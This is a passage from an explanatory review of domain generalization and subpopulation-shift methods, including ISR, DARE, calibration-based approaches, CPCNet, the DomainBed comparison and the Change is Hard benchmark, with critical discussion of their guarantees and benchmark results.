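The result on Coloured MNIST is the strongest of the three. ISR on an ERM network also did better than a network trained with IRM, which reached 73.9%, and slightly better than IRM with an additional penalty on the variance of the features, which reached 77.8%. Adding ISR to these two networks raised their accuracy to 82.0% and 83.0%. But ISR on the ERM network still left half of the gap to the oracle. This may be because the features do not follow the linear model or because the rare combinations had too few training examples for accurate averages. The number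 of environments is unlikely to be the reason, because Wang and colleagues used the ten colours as environments, and with ten digits ISR-Multiclass can in principle identify up to 90 spurious directions.

Accuracy on the worst of the 100 groups rose from 0% to 21.9%, but with a standard deviation of 13.4 points over five trials. The minimum is noisy because there are so many groups, each with only about 300 test images. The average over the ten worst groups is steadier, and it rose from 2.4% to 39.6%.

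The gains on the two regression datasets were much smaller. On Fashion-MNIST, a network trained with MixUp, a common technique that adds blends of pairs of training examples, had an average error of 0.250 without any environment labels, almost as low as the 0.247 for ERM with ISR. A network trained with IRM had an average error of 0.255 with or without ISR.

On Law School, unlike on Waterbirds and CelebA, ISR on an ERM network did better than GroupDRO or reweighting alone, with a worst-group R² of 0.193 against 0.172 for GroupDRO and 0.173 for reweighting. The share of the gap closed may understate the methods' performance on this dataset, because Wang and colleagues trained the oracle on the test set. Some of the oracle's R² of 0.321 could reflect overfitting.

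### Two-stage training

Researchers have also tested other methods with guarantees on data with subpopulation shift. As in the ISR experiments, they tested methods they had proposed themselves, but they used different measures, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved a result that helps explain why GroupDRO failed with ordinary settings. They studied linear classifiers with more dimensions than training examples, which can usually fit the training data perfectly. Their model has two environments and one spurious direction. The spurious feature's mean is a fixed vector multiplied by θ₁ in the first environment and by θ₂ in the second.

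In some versions of this model, any learning method that fits all the training data with a positive margin (so that no example lies on the decision boundary) will very probably produce a classifier that does no better than chance in the worst environment. An invariant classifier that fits the data perfectly exists, but no method can reliably pick it out. In very high dimensions, a learned classifier is essentially a weighted sum of the training examples. Fitting the examples from an environment with a strong spurious correlation requires giving them substantial total weight, and the spurious signal they share builds up in the sum.

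Wald and colleagues' solution is to learn in two stages:

1. Split the data from each environment in half, and use the first halves to train a separate classifier for each environment.
2. Use the second halves to choose how much weight to give each classifier, on the condition that positive examples from both environments receive the same average score.

For example, suppose θ₁ is 1 and θ₂ is 0.5. Apart from noise, both classifiers contain the full invariant signal, but the first adds all of the spurious signal and the second adds half of it. The condition leads to weights of −0.5 and 1, which cancel the spurious signal and leave half the invariant one. The second stage fits only two weights, so it can't overfit the way a classifier with thousands of weights can.

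The guarantee for this method holds for finite samples, unlike those for IRM and ISR. It also needs only two environments, the number in Waterbirds, but it covers only one spurious direction. In a simulation with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1, GroupDRO, CORAL and two similar methods improved on ERM when there were few dimensions. With enough dimensions, they all fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, while the two-stage method still worked.

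On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random features computed from a pretrained ResNet-18. They measured how much the false negative rate differed between the two backgrounds, with and without a penalty on this difference. For an ordinary linear classifier, the penalty reduced the difference when there were fewer than about 1,000 features, but had almost no effect above that number, where the classifier fitted the training data perfectly. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

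This supports the theory, but the practical benefit was modest. The experiment also used a simplified version of the method, with a penalty instead of a strict condition and the same data for both stages. A smaller difference in false negatives doesn't necessarily mean higher worst-group accuracy, so the 20% cannot be compared with ISR's gains.

### Calibration across environments

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the patients it gives a 90% chance of illness are ill. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) proposed using calibration to detect spurious features. If 85% of the patients given a 90% chance are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier is probably relying on a feature whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals.

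Wald and colleagues proved that, in a linear Gaussian model with d_s spurious dimensions, a linear classifier that is calibrated in every training environment gives no weight to spurious features if there are more than 2d_s environments and they differ enough. This is about twice as many environments as IRM needs. Even one spurious dimension requires three environments, so the theorem does not apply to Waterbirds, CelebA or MultiNLI as Wang and colleagues divided them. Calibration also does not guarantee a useful classifier, since one that always predicts the overall frequency of the label can be calibrated. In practice, Wald and colleagues therefore combined calibration with ordinary training.

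They tested subpopulation shift on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where the task is to detect toxic ones and the environments are demographic groups. They compared three ways of calibrating a trained BERT model. Naive calibration adjusts the model's scores using data pooled from all environments, while robust calibration minimizes the error in the worst environment. CLOvE fine-tunes the model's top layers with a penalty for poor calibration in each environment. The table gives accuracy in percent.

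| Training method | Original model | Naive calibration | Robust calibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| GroupDRO | 71.7 | 76.2 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM | 40.6 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 68.5 |

It is unclear exactly what these figures measure, because Wald and colleagues discuss them as worst-case performance in the text but call them average group accuracy in the table caption.

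Most of the improvement for ERM, 13 points, came from naive calibration, which ignores the environments. Naive calibration never reverses the order of two comments' scores, so it can change predictions only by moving the cutoff above which the model calls a comment toxic. It cannot make the score less dependent on a spurious feature, so the theorem does not explain those 13 points. For ERM, using the environments added 2 points with robust calibration and 3 with CLOvE, but it added nothing for IRM.

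### Invariance without a linear model

The methods described so far have guarantees only for linear models. Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan removed this restriction in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024). They assume that some subset of the input variables predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment, and use neural networks to estimate that relation, which can be nonlinear. Their guarantee holds for finite samples if the environments differ enough to identify the right relation.

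This does not directly solve the problem for photographs, because the invariant part must be a subset of the observed variables, whereas ISR allows it to be any linear combination of them. No fixed set of pixels represents the bird in every Waterbirds image, and a single output of a network's last hidden layer may depend on both the bird and the background. The guarantee would apply to frozen features only if some of those outputs did not depend on the background, or if a transformation first separated the bird from the background.

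## How do these methods do on benchmarks with unseen domains?

A network can fail on an unseen domain because its features lack the information needed to classify the new images, or because the features contain that information but the final layer relies on the wrong ones. Methods that refit only the final layer can help in the second case but not the first. In the paper that introduced DARE, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested which case is more common.

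They finetuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on all but one of a benchmark's domains. They then froze the features and fitted a new linear classifier on them, using labelled images from every domain, including the one left out. They call this "cheating" because the test domain is supposed to be unavailable in domain generalization. They did not train on the images used to measure accuracy. For comparison, they also trained an entire network on all the domains.

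Using test-domain data to train only the classifier raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the best ERM results of the time. This worked about as well as training the whole network with test-domain data on most domains, better on some, and about 5 points worse on a few. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM's features may already be "good enough", and that the main difficulty is finding a robust classifier for them.

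A control experiment weakens the claim that ERM had learned these features from the training domains. When the researchers used the pretrained network without finetuning, the classifier trained with test-domain data often still beat ordinary ERM by a large margin, although usually by less than before. Much of the useful information was therefore already in the pretrained network. The exception was DomainNet, where the pretrained features were clearly insufficient. The advantage over ordinary ERM also shrank when the researchers greatly reduced the number of features.

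The experiment shows that a good linear classifier exists, but not that any method could find it without labels from the test domain. For example, a feature might indicate a dog in photographs, paintings and cartoons but a horse in sketches. A classifier trained partly on labelled sketches can learn to give this feature little weight, but the other three domains contain no evidence of the problem. *Understanding Domain Generalization* cites the finding about ERM's features as one reason to ask when specialized algorithms can beat ERM, and attributes some of these algorithms' success to robustness to label noise.

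### How DARE works

ISR removes the directions in which environments differ. DARE instead tries to undo the differences, so that one classifier can use the same features everywhere. It has four steps:

1. For each training environment e, compute the mean μ_e and the covariance matrix Σ_e of the frozen features, with all classes pooled.
2. Whiten the features of each environment by subtracting its mean and multiplying by Σ_e^(−1/2). The features then have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
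3. Fit one linear classifier to the whitened data from all environments, on the condition that the environment means have no effect on its predictions.
4. For an image from a new domain, multiply the features by the average of the training environments' matrices Σ_e^(−1/2), and apply the classifier.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the following problem:

minimize Σ_e E_e[ℓ(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)(x − μ_e), y)] over β, subject to softmax(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)μ_e) = (1/k, …, 1/k) for every training environment e.

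Here β contains the classifier's weights, ℓ is the logistic loss and k is the number of classes. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so the condition means that the classifier must assign every class the same probability when the input equals an environment's mean.

The condition is there because the new domain's mean is unknown, so step 4 can't subtract it. If the classifier doesn't use the directions in which the training means lie, a different mean along those directions can't change its predictions.

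A small regression example shows how this differs from IRM. The target is the sum of two independent hidden features, A and B, each with variance 1, plus noise. A is doubled in photographs and multiplied by 4 in sketches, while B has a mean of 1 in photographs and −1 in sketches.

The best coefficient for predicting the target from the observed A is 1/2 in photographs and 1/4 in sketches. IRM would therefore discard A. The best coefficient for B is 1 in both, so IRM would keep B.

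DARE instead uses A and gives B no weight, because B's nonzero means would otherwise affect the prediction. Whitening divides A by 2 in photographs and by 4 in sketches, which makes A's coefficient 1 in both.

In a new domain, DARE multiplies A by the average of 1/2 and 1/4, which is 0.375. If the domain multiplies A by 3, the correct factor is 1/3, so DARE's prediction is 12.5% too large. Changes in B don't affect the prediction. IRM's predictor would do better if only the mean of B changed, but DARE's would be safer if the new domain greatly stretched B.

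Real features required some adjustments. Many domains had fewer images than the network had features, so their covariance matrices had no inverse. Rosenfeld and colleagues solved this by mixing each matrix with the identity matrix, giving the identity a weight of 10%, or 1% on the much larger DomainNet. They also replaced the strict condition on the means with a penalty. The optimization problem remained convex, and any penalty strength of about 1 or more gave practically the same accuracy. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy, and leaving out the covariance adjustment did so in almost all cases.

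### What DARE guarantees

In DARE's model, the best linear predictor from the hidden features has the same coefficients, β*, in every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that DARE is minimax, meaning that no other linear predictor has a lower worst-case error over a certain set of test environments. That set has three restrictions:

- The mean of the hidden features has length at most ρ.
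- In the directions that DARE keeps, the guessed adjustment is accurate enough that using the true coefficients gives a lower error than always predicting zero.
- Errors in the adjustment mix the kept directions with the dropped ones only to a limited extent, measured by a constant B.

There is no limit on how much the dropped directions can change, apart from the bound on the mean. DARE's worst-case error over this set is

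(1 + ρ²) · (‖β*‖² + 2B·‖β*_kept‖·‖β*_dropped‖),

where β*_kept and β*_dropped are the parts of β* in the kept and dropped directions. The error is the expected squared difference from the best possible prediction. For classification, it compares log-odds. The proof also requires the environments' distortions to share certain axes, because otherwise whitening could not identify them.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the example, where β* is (1, 1), DARE's worst-case error with B = 0 and ρ = 1 is 2 × 2 = 4, the same as always predicting zero. This tie occurs for any β* and ρ when B = 0. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge the tie in their proof and note that DARE only approaches this value without reaching it. If B is greater than zero, the formula gives DARE a higher worst-case error than always predicting zero, so the minimax claim strictly holds only for B = 0. They mention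 some cases where B is zero, such as when all environments share an invariant subspace.

However, squared error can be a poor guide to classification accuracy. In the example, the second restriction allows a new domain to multiply A by up to 5.33. At that limit, DARE's prediction from A is twice as large as it should be, which gives the same squared error as ignoring A. But the prediction still has the right sign, which is all that matters for classification.

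The theorem holds for any number of training environments because its restrictions depend on which directions DARE drops. DARE can drop at most one direction per environment mean. With the three training domains of PACS, VLCS or Office-Home, it keeps at least 2,045 of the 2,048 directions in a ResNet-50's feature space, and the guarantee requires the guessed adjustment to be reasonably accurate in all of them together. DARE can therefore offer a guarantee with very few environments, but only for test domains that resemble the training domains in most respects.

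More environments do not always help. If there were as many environments as features and the means varied enough, the regression version of DARE would drop every direction and always predict zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider this case unrealistic and expect ERM to do well with that many environments anyway.

### Results on four benchmarks

In their main experiment, Rosenfeld and colleagues held out each domain in turn and finetuned a ResNet-50 on the others with ERM. They then compared five ways of fitting a linear classifier to its frozen features. One was reweighted ERM, which gives each training domain the same total weight however many images it has. This method is not guaranteed to ignore spurious features.

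The table gives accuracy on the held-out domain in percent, averaged over the domains of each benchmark.

| Method | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 40.1 |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 41.9 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
| GroupDRO | 67.3 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 40.2 |
| DARE | 69.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 42.4 |

DARE beat ERM most clearly on Office-Home, by 2.9 to 3.4 points on each of the four domains. It also did better on all six DomainNet domains, but the gains varied. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 61.7% on clip art, but only from 12.6% to 13.1% on Quickdraw, a set of rough doodles.

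On PACS, DARE gained 1.8 points over ERM on sketches, less than the margin of error for either method. On VLCS, it gained 2.4 points on the SUN09 domain and lost 3.6 on LabelMe. Overall, DARE had the higher mean accuracy on 15 of the 18 domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that DARE "consistently bests" ERM, which is fair for Office-Home and DomainNet but not for VLCS.

The DARE paper describes the method's strong performance as somewhat surprising, because methods designed for the worst case are often less accurate in milder ones. But the gains are small compared with the 10 to 15 points from the diagnostic experiment. If the features do allow such high accuracy, DARE achieves only a small part of the possible gain without labels from the test domain.

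### How much comes from equal weighting?

IRM had higher accuracy than ERM on 13 of the 18 domains, and GroupDRO did on 12. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that in experiments that train the whole network, both methods had done much worse than ERM on DomainNet, by 5 to 10 points on some domains. They suggest that the methods may learn worse features than ERM or may be harder to optimize in a deep network. Either explanation would be a reason to let ERM learn the features and use the other methods only for the classifier.

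The researchers conclude that IRM's advantage over ERM came mainly from weighting the domains equally, so it is not evidence that IRM's invariance penalty helps. Reweighted ERM, which weights the domains equally without the penalty, did about as well as IRM on all four benchmarks, and it matched or beat GroupDRO on VLCS and DomainNet. IRM's accuracy also tended to fall when the researchers strengthened its penalty.

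DARE's objective also gives each domain equal weight, so the comparison with reweighted ERM matters here too. Averaged over the four benchmarks, DARE was 1.6 points better than ERM and reweighted ERM was 0.8 points better than ERM, so equal weighting alone could account for about half of DARE's gain. It could account for about 1.8 of the 2.3 points on DomainNet, but only about a third of the gain on Office-Home, where the case for DARE's adjustments is strongest.

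IRM's penalty makes sense only if there are both features and a classifier to train, so the researchers gave it an extra linear layer. This made its objective non-convex, which removed a practical advantage of linear classifiers. IRM often diverged at the default learning rate, so they lowered the rate for every method until IRM converged reliably. The other methods, whose objectives were convex, showed no effect from this change.

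### Limits of the comparison

All five methods used the same features in each trial, which makes the comparison fairer but also makes their results correlated. Rosenfeld and colleagues used paired tests to account for this, but the three trials provide little information about how much the results would vary with different features.

The researchers also tuned the networks less than is usual for these benchmarks. In each trial, they tried five random combinations of finetuning settings and kept the one with the best validation accuracy on the training domains. They warn that the resulting scores are not directly comparable with published ones.

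The difference matters because DARE's gains are small. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported accuracies of 67.5% on Office-Home, 85.7% on PACS, 77.4% on VLCS and 41.2% on DomainNet for whole networks trained with ERM. DARE scores higher on three of these benchmarks and lower on PACS, but the differences could come from tuning as well as from the method. The comparison within Rosenfeld and colleagues' table is better evidence about the classifier, although it can't show whether DARE would help with better-tuned features.

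The experiments also depart from the theory because the researchers stopped training once validation accuracy on the training domains stopped improving. Accuracy usually peaked within the first five passes through the data. The theorem describes the exact solution to DARE's problem, and an early-stopped classifier may be quite different from it. They stopped every method early, so this does not obviously favour DARE.

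Rosenfeld and colleagues also considered the case where unlabelled images from the new domain are available at test time. DARE can then whiten the features with that domain's own covariance matrix instead of the average, and it no longer needs the condition on the means. They proved that the error of the regression version shrinks as the numbers of training and test images grow. But the theorem requires a number of images on the order of the square of the number of features, which is about 4.2 million for a ResNet-50. In their experiments, this version did not beat existing methods designed for unlabelled test data, and they suggest that having too few images may be the reason.

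### Whitening without environments

DARE's whitening step could help for a reason unrelated to differences between environments. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) studied linear classifiers on frozen features and whitened all the training data together, without environment labels.

Their argument starts from the same effect that makes ISR's shrinking work. The usual penalty on squared weights is larger when a classifier relies on a low-variance direction than when it relies on a high-variance one. The classifier therefore relies more on high-variance directions, even when other directions are equally informative. Whitening removes this tendency by giving every direction the same variance. Holstege and colleagues showed that a similar tendency exists without a penalty if the classifier separates the training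 data perfectly with the smallest possible weights, as classifiers trained by gradient descent tend to do.

Whitening helps against spurious features only if they have high variance. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over the original features, and results on CelebA also improved significantly. On MultiNLI, the classifier shifted towards lower-variance directions as expected, but its worst-group accuracy did not change significantly. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words, the spurious feature in MultiNLI, may not correspond to a high-variance feature.

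These datasets test subpopulation shift, so the results do not show that pooled whitening would help on Office-Home or DomainNet. They do suggest a useful control for DARE. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared whitening each environment separately with no covariance whitening, which cannot show whether the gains come from the separate adjustments or from whitening in general. Reweighted ERM on features whitened with one pooled covariance matrix would help separate these explanations. If it did as well as DARE, the gains would be little evidence for DARE's model of how environments differ.

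### Common principal components

A more recent method uses a similar idea about covariance matrices but trains the whole network. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, assume that the features of every domain vary along the same perpendicular directions, though the amount of variation along each direction can differ. Rosenfeld and colleagues list such shared directions among the cases where B is zero in DARE's guarantee.

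The method, CPCNet, first compresses the network's features to 256 dimensions. It then estimates the shared directions from the covariance matrices of the training domains and penalizes any remaining correlations between features along different directions. It expresses the compressed features in these directions and uses them to scale and shift the original 2,048 features before classification. A variant, PP-CPCNet, finds the directions without computing covariance matrices, which are unreliable when each training batch has only a few images per domain.

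Chen and Seghouane show that their algorithms recover the shared directions about as well as the classical statistical method on a small dataset of flower measurements. This comparison checks the optimization but gives no evidence that the directions will be the same in a new domain. They also do not prove a bound on the error in an unseen domain.

They tested the method on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 networks they trained under the same protocol. IB-IRM is IRM with an added information-bottleneck penalty, which discourages the network from keeping unnecessary information.

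| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.1 | 74.5 | 67.1 | 49.0 | 68.7 |
| IB-IRM | 82.0 | 76.4 | 58.1 | 42.8 | 64.8 |
| CPCNet | 85.5 | 75.9 | 69.3 | 47.4 | 69.5 |
| PP-CPCNet | 85.1 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 47.5 | 69.2 |

CPCNet gained 1.4 to 2.2 points over ERM on three benchmarks but lost 1.6 on Terra Incognita. Its average gain of 0.8 points is small, and Chen and Seghouane describe the improvements over existing methods as "relatively modest in some settings". A method that matches the distribution of errors across domains, without looking for shared directions, averaged 69.4%, almost the same as CPCNet.

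How CPCNet compares with ERM again depends on the baseline. On PACS, CPCNet scores slightly below the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported for ERM, and on VLCS it scores 1.5 points below their ERM result. Chen and Seghouane's own ERM networks did worse than the published ones on both benchmarks, so part of CPCNet's apparent gain could disappear with a stronger baseline.

With newer and larger networks, CPCNet and its variant reached averages of up to 77.2%. The summary of results has no ERM scores for those networks, so it does not show how much of the increase came from the method rather than the network.

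## How strong is well-tuned ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed testbed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* to compare methods under equal conditions. ERM accuracies from DomainBed put the gains of DARE and CPCNet in doubt.

### The DomainBed comparison

The first release contained nine algorithms and seven image datasets: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet, Terra Incognita and two variants of the MNIST digits, one rotated and one coloured. The procedure was the same for every algorithm:

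1. Hold out one domain for testing, and set aside 20% of the images in each domain for choosing settings.
2. Train 20 networks on the rest of the training domains, each with randomly drawn hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the experimenter fixes before training). Except on the digits, all 20 start from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and use the same augmentations, such as random crops and colour changes.
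3. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.

The researchers repeated the study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. Their standard errors therefore include random variation from the hyperparameter search, which earlier papers often ignored.

The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the algorithms when the selected network was the one with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Mixup here blends images from different domains.

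| Algorithm | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 67.0 |
| CORAL | 77.7 ± 0.5 | 86.0 ± 0.2 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 0.8 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 67.2 |
| Mixup | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.1 | 48.9 ± 0.8 | 39.6 ± 0.1 | 67.1 |
| IRM | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 66.6 ± 1.0 | 47.9 ± 0.7 | 35.7 ± 1.9 | 66.0 |
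| GroupDRO | 77.2 ± 0.6 | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 47.0 ± 0.3 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 65.5 |

CORAL had the highest average of the nine algorithms. If the errors on different datasets are independent, its lead of 0.2 points over ERM has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the two are indistinguishable. IRM and GroupDRO were 1.0 and 1.5 points below ERM, mostly because they did worse on DomainNet.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules they tried. The 2021 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms and reached the same conclusion. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that improvement "proved challenging" on these datasets, but they do not claim it is impossible.

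### Why earlier papers had found gains

DomainBed's ERM also beat the best earlier results for specialized methods, by 1.2 points on PACS, 1.5 on VLCS and 2.0 on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to strong augmentation, careful tuning and a larger network than the ResNet-18 used in most earlier work on PACS and VLCS. The result shows that the earlier papers had compared their methods with a weak baseline. It does not refute those papers, because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, competing methods might also improve with the same techniques.

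*Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (Sivaprasad, Goindani et al., 2021) measured how much the network, optimizer and augmentation affect ERM's accuracy on PACS. With the large Inception-ResNet network, switching from Adam to stochastic gradient descent raised average accuracy from about 78% to 87%, and adding augmentation raised it to 89%. With the older and smaller AlexNet, the same optimizer and augmentation gave only 73%. These differences are several times larger than those between algorithms in DomainBed. However, the researchers chose their settings using the test domain, so the absolute accuracies are optimistic.

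Tuning is another source of apparent gains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no explanation in some papers of how the hyperparameters were chosen, so they may have been tuned on the test data.

A rerun by Chen and Seghouane shows how much a gain can depend on the experimental conditions. An earlier paper had reported 56.4% on Terra Incognita for ERM with an information-bottleneck penalty, 10.3 points above the 46.1% that a standard benchmark listed for plain ERM. When Chen and Seghouane trained both themselves, the version with the penalty reached 50.3% and plain ERM 49.0%, a gap of 1.3 points.

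ERM may also be hard to beat because training on several domains already pushes a network towards shared features. Sivaprasad and colleagues argue that it does, since a shortcut that works in only one domain cannot fit the rest of the data. They tested this with digits whose background revealed the label, through its shade of grey in one domain and its texture in another. A network trained on only the first domain classified 16.4% of plain digits correctly, one trained on only the second classified 14.8%, and one trained on both classified 24%.

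The effect is real but limited, since 24% is still a poor result for ten digits. A network trained on pooled data can use shade or texture, whichever is present. ERM also does not get this benefit when the same spurious feature predicts the label in every training domain, as the background does in Waterbirds.

### Choosing settings without test data

Choosing one of 20 networks normally requires validation data that resemble the test data. Domain generalization rules these out, so any selection rule has to assume something about how the new domain relates to the training domains. DomainBed includes three rules:

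- **Training-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on images set aside from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** holds out each training domain in turn, trains on the others, and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains. It assumes that all the domains come from one wider population of domains.
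- **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, uses labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, and they limited it to one check of each of the 20 finished networks.

The table shows how the rules affected the accuracy of ERM and IRM, in percent.

| Dataset and algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
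|---|---|---|---|
| All seven datasets, ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| All seven datasets, IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Terra Incognita, ERM | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| Terra Incognita, IRM | 47.9 | 44.0 | 50.9 |
| Coloured MNIST, ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Coloured MNIST, IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

Changing the model-selection rule moved ERM's average by up to 5.1 points, while changing the algorithm under training-domain validation moved the average by at most 1.7. A paper could therefore report a gain of about two points for a method no better than ERM if the method was tuned on the test domain and ERM was tuned on the training domains.

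Most of the drop under leave-one-domain-out selection comes from Coloured MNIST, which has only three domains. One is held out for testing and another for validation, so the settings are chosen using networks trained on a single domain.

Training-domain validation was the better of the two usable rules, but it can work against methods that seek invariant features. The optimal invariant predictor can be much less accurate than ERM on data resembling the training set, so the rule could reject it even if it were one of the 20 candidates. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the method solves its objective exactly, with no penalty strength to choose.

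*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) argues that selecting models by validation accuracy alone tends to favour ERM, because ERM minimizes the loss on the training domains. The paper proposes choosing a network that has high validation accuracy and whose features vary little across the training domains. This rule has the same limit as domain generalization methods, because a spurious feature can look stable across three training domains and change in the fourth, held-out domain.

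Another option is to reserve a whole environment for validation, as *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did with medical data. In some of its experiments, the spurious correlation's strength in the validation environment was between its strengths in the training and test environments. Such an environment is very informative, but a practitioner can't count on having one. Reserving an environment also leaves fewer for training, which is a problem for methods that need a minimum number of them. On PACS, it would leave two training domains instead of three.

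Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method incomplete unless its inventors specify how to choose its settings. By this standard, the guarantees for IRM and ISR cover incomplete methods.

### Does a tie on average hide gains under severe shifts?

One objection to DomainBed is that it averages results over mild and severe shifts. A method designed for the worst case might beat ERM on the severe shifts, do slightly worse on the mild ones, and end up with about the same average.

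Coloured MNIST is the best test of this reply because it was designed to make ERM fail. The label depends on the digit's shape, but colour predicts the label better than shape does in two of the domains and usually indicates the wrong label in the third. With test-domain validation, IRM was 11.7 points better than ERM on this dataset and an average of 1.8 points worse on the other six. The overall averages of 69.2% and 68.9% therefore obscure a large gain on one dataset.

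With training-domain validation, though, the gain disappears. IRM could produce better networks, but nothing in the training domains identified them. The reply is therefore right about what IRM can do under a severe shift, but it overstates what a user without test data could get from it.

On natural images, IRM does not show the expected pattern of larger gains over ERM on harder domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists accuracies for each domain of PACS. On photographs, the easiest domain, IRM scores 95.8% and ERM 95.9%. On sketches, IRM scores 71.1% against ERM's 77.1%, its largest shortfall. SAGM, which combines gradient matching with a search for flat minima, does show the pattern. It beats ERM by 0.5 points on photographs, about 4 on sketches and about 5 on cartoons, although its sketch result has a margin of error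 of 3.2 points.

Other work supports the idea that the best method depends on the shift. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, trained a selector on many datasets with different kinds of shift. Using only a new dataset's characteristics, the selector could identify algorithms that performed well on it. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that spurious correlations were significantly harder for models than other kinds of shift, including some combinations of them. DomainBed's natural-image datasets were not built around a known spurious correlation, so they may miss the cases where specialized methods help most.

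### Subpopulation shift

Specialized methods have a better record on subpopulation shift. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, then retrained the model using the best combination with three random seeds.

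They distinguish four kinds of shift, which can occur together:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test data.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attributes are much rarer than others in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalization:** some attributes in the test data never appear in training.

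Their main results are for the hardest setting, where neither the training nor the validation data has attribute labels. Methods that need groups, such as GroupDRO, then treat each class as a group. This is why GroupDRO reached only 73.1% on Waterbirds here, compared with the 90.8% that Wang and colleagues obtained with background labels.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Classifier retraining (CRT) and deep feature reweighting (DFR) train a network in the ordinary way, then retrain its classifier on balanced data.

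| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | GroupDRO | CRT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Both imbalances | 41.7 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
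| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | Attribute generalization, both imbalances | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Living17 (animals) | Attribute generalization | 27.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.3 |
| Average of all 12 | | 59.9 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 66.2 |

The methods helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance, in some cases by more than 30 points, but helped little with attribute imbalance. Yang and colleagues report no progress on attribute generalization, the setting most like an unseen domain. This is slightly too pessimistic for Living17, where a variant of CRT reached 33.1%, but on NICO++ only two of the 16 alternatives to ERM beat it.

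In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of either the features or the classifier. Balancing the classifier improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, but not under attribute imbalance. Balancing the features gained 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and nothing under the other two shifts. They conclude that ERM's features are good enough only for certain shifts, which qualifies the finding by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

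The comparison includes IRM, CORAL and a related method, but the main results omit all three. The comparison does not include ISR or DARE. The large gains are therefore evidence for rebalancing and worst-class training, but not for or against methods with few-environment guarantees.

#### Selection by worst-class accuracy

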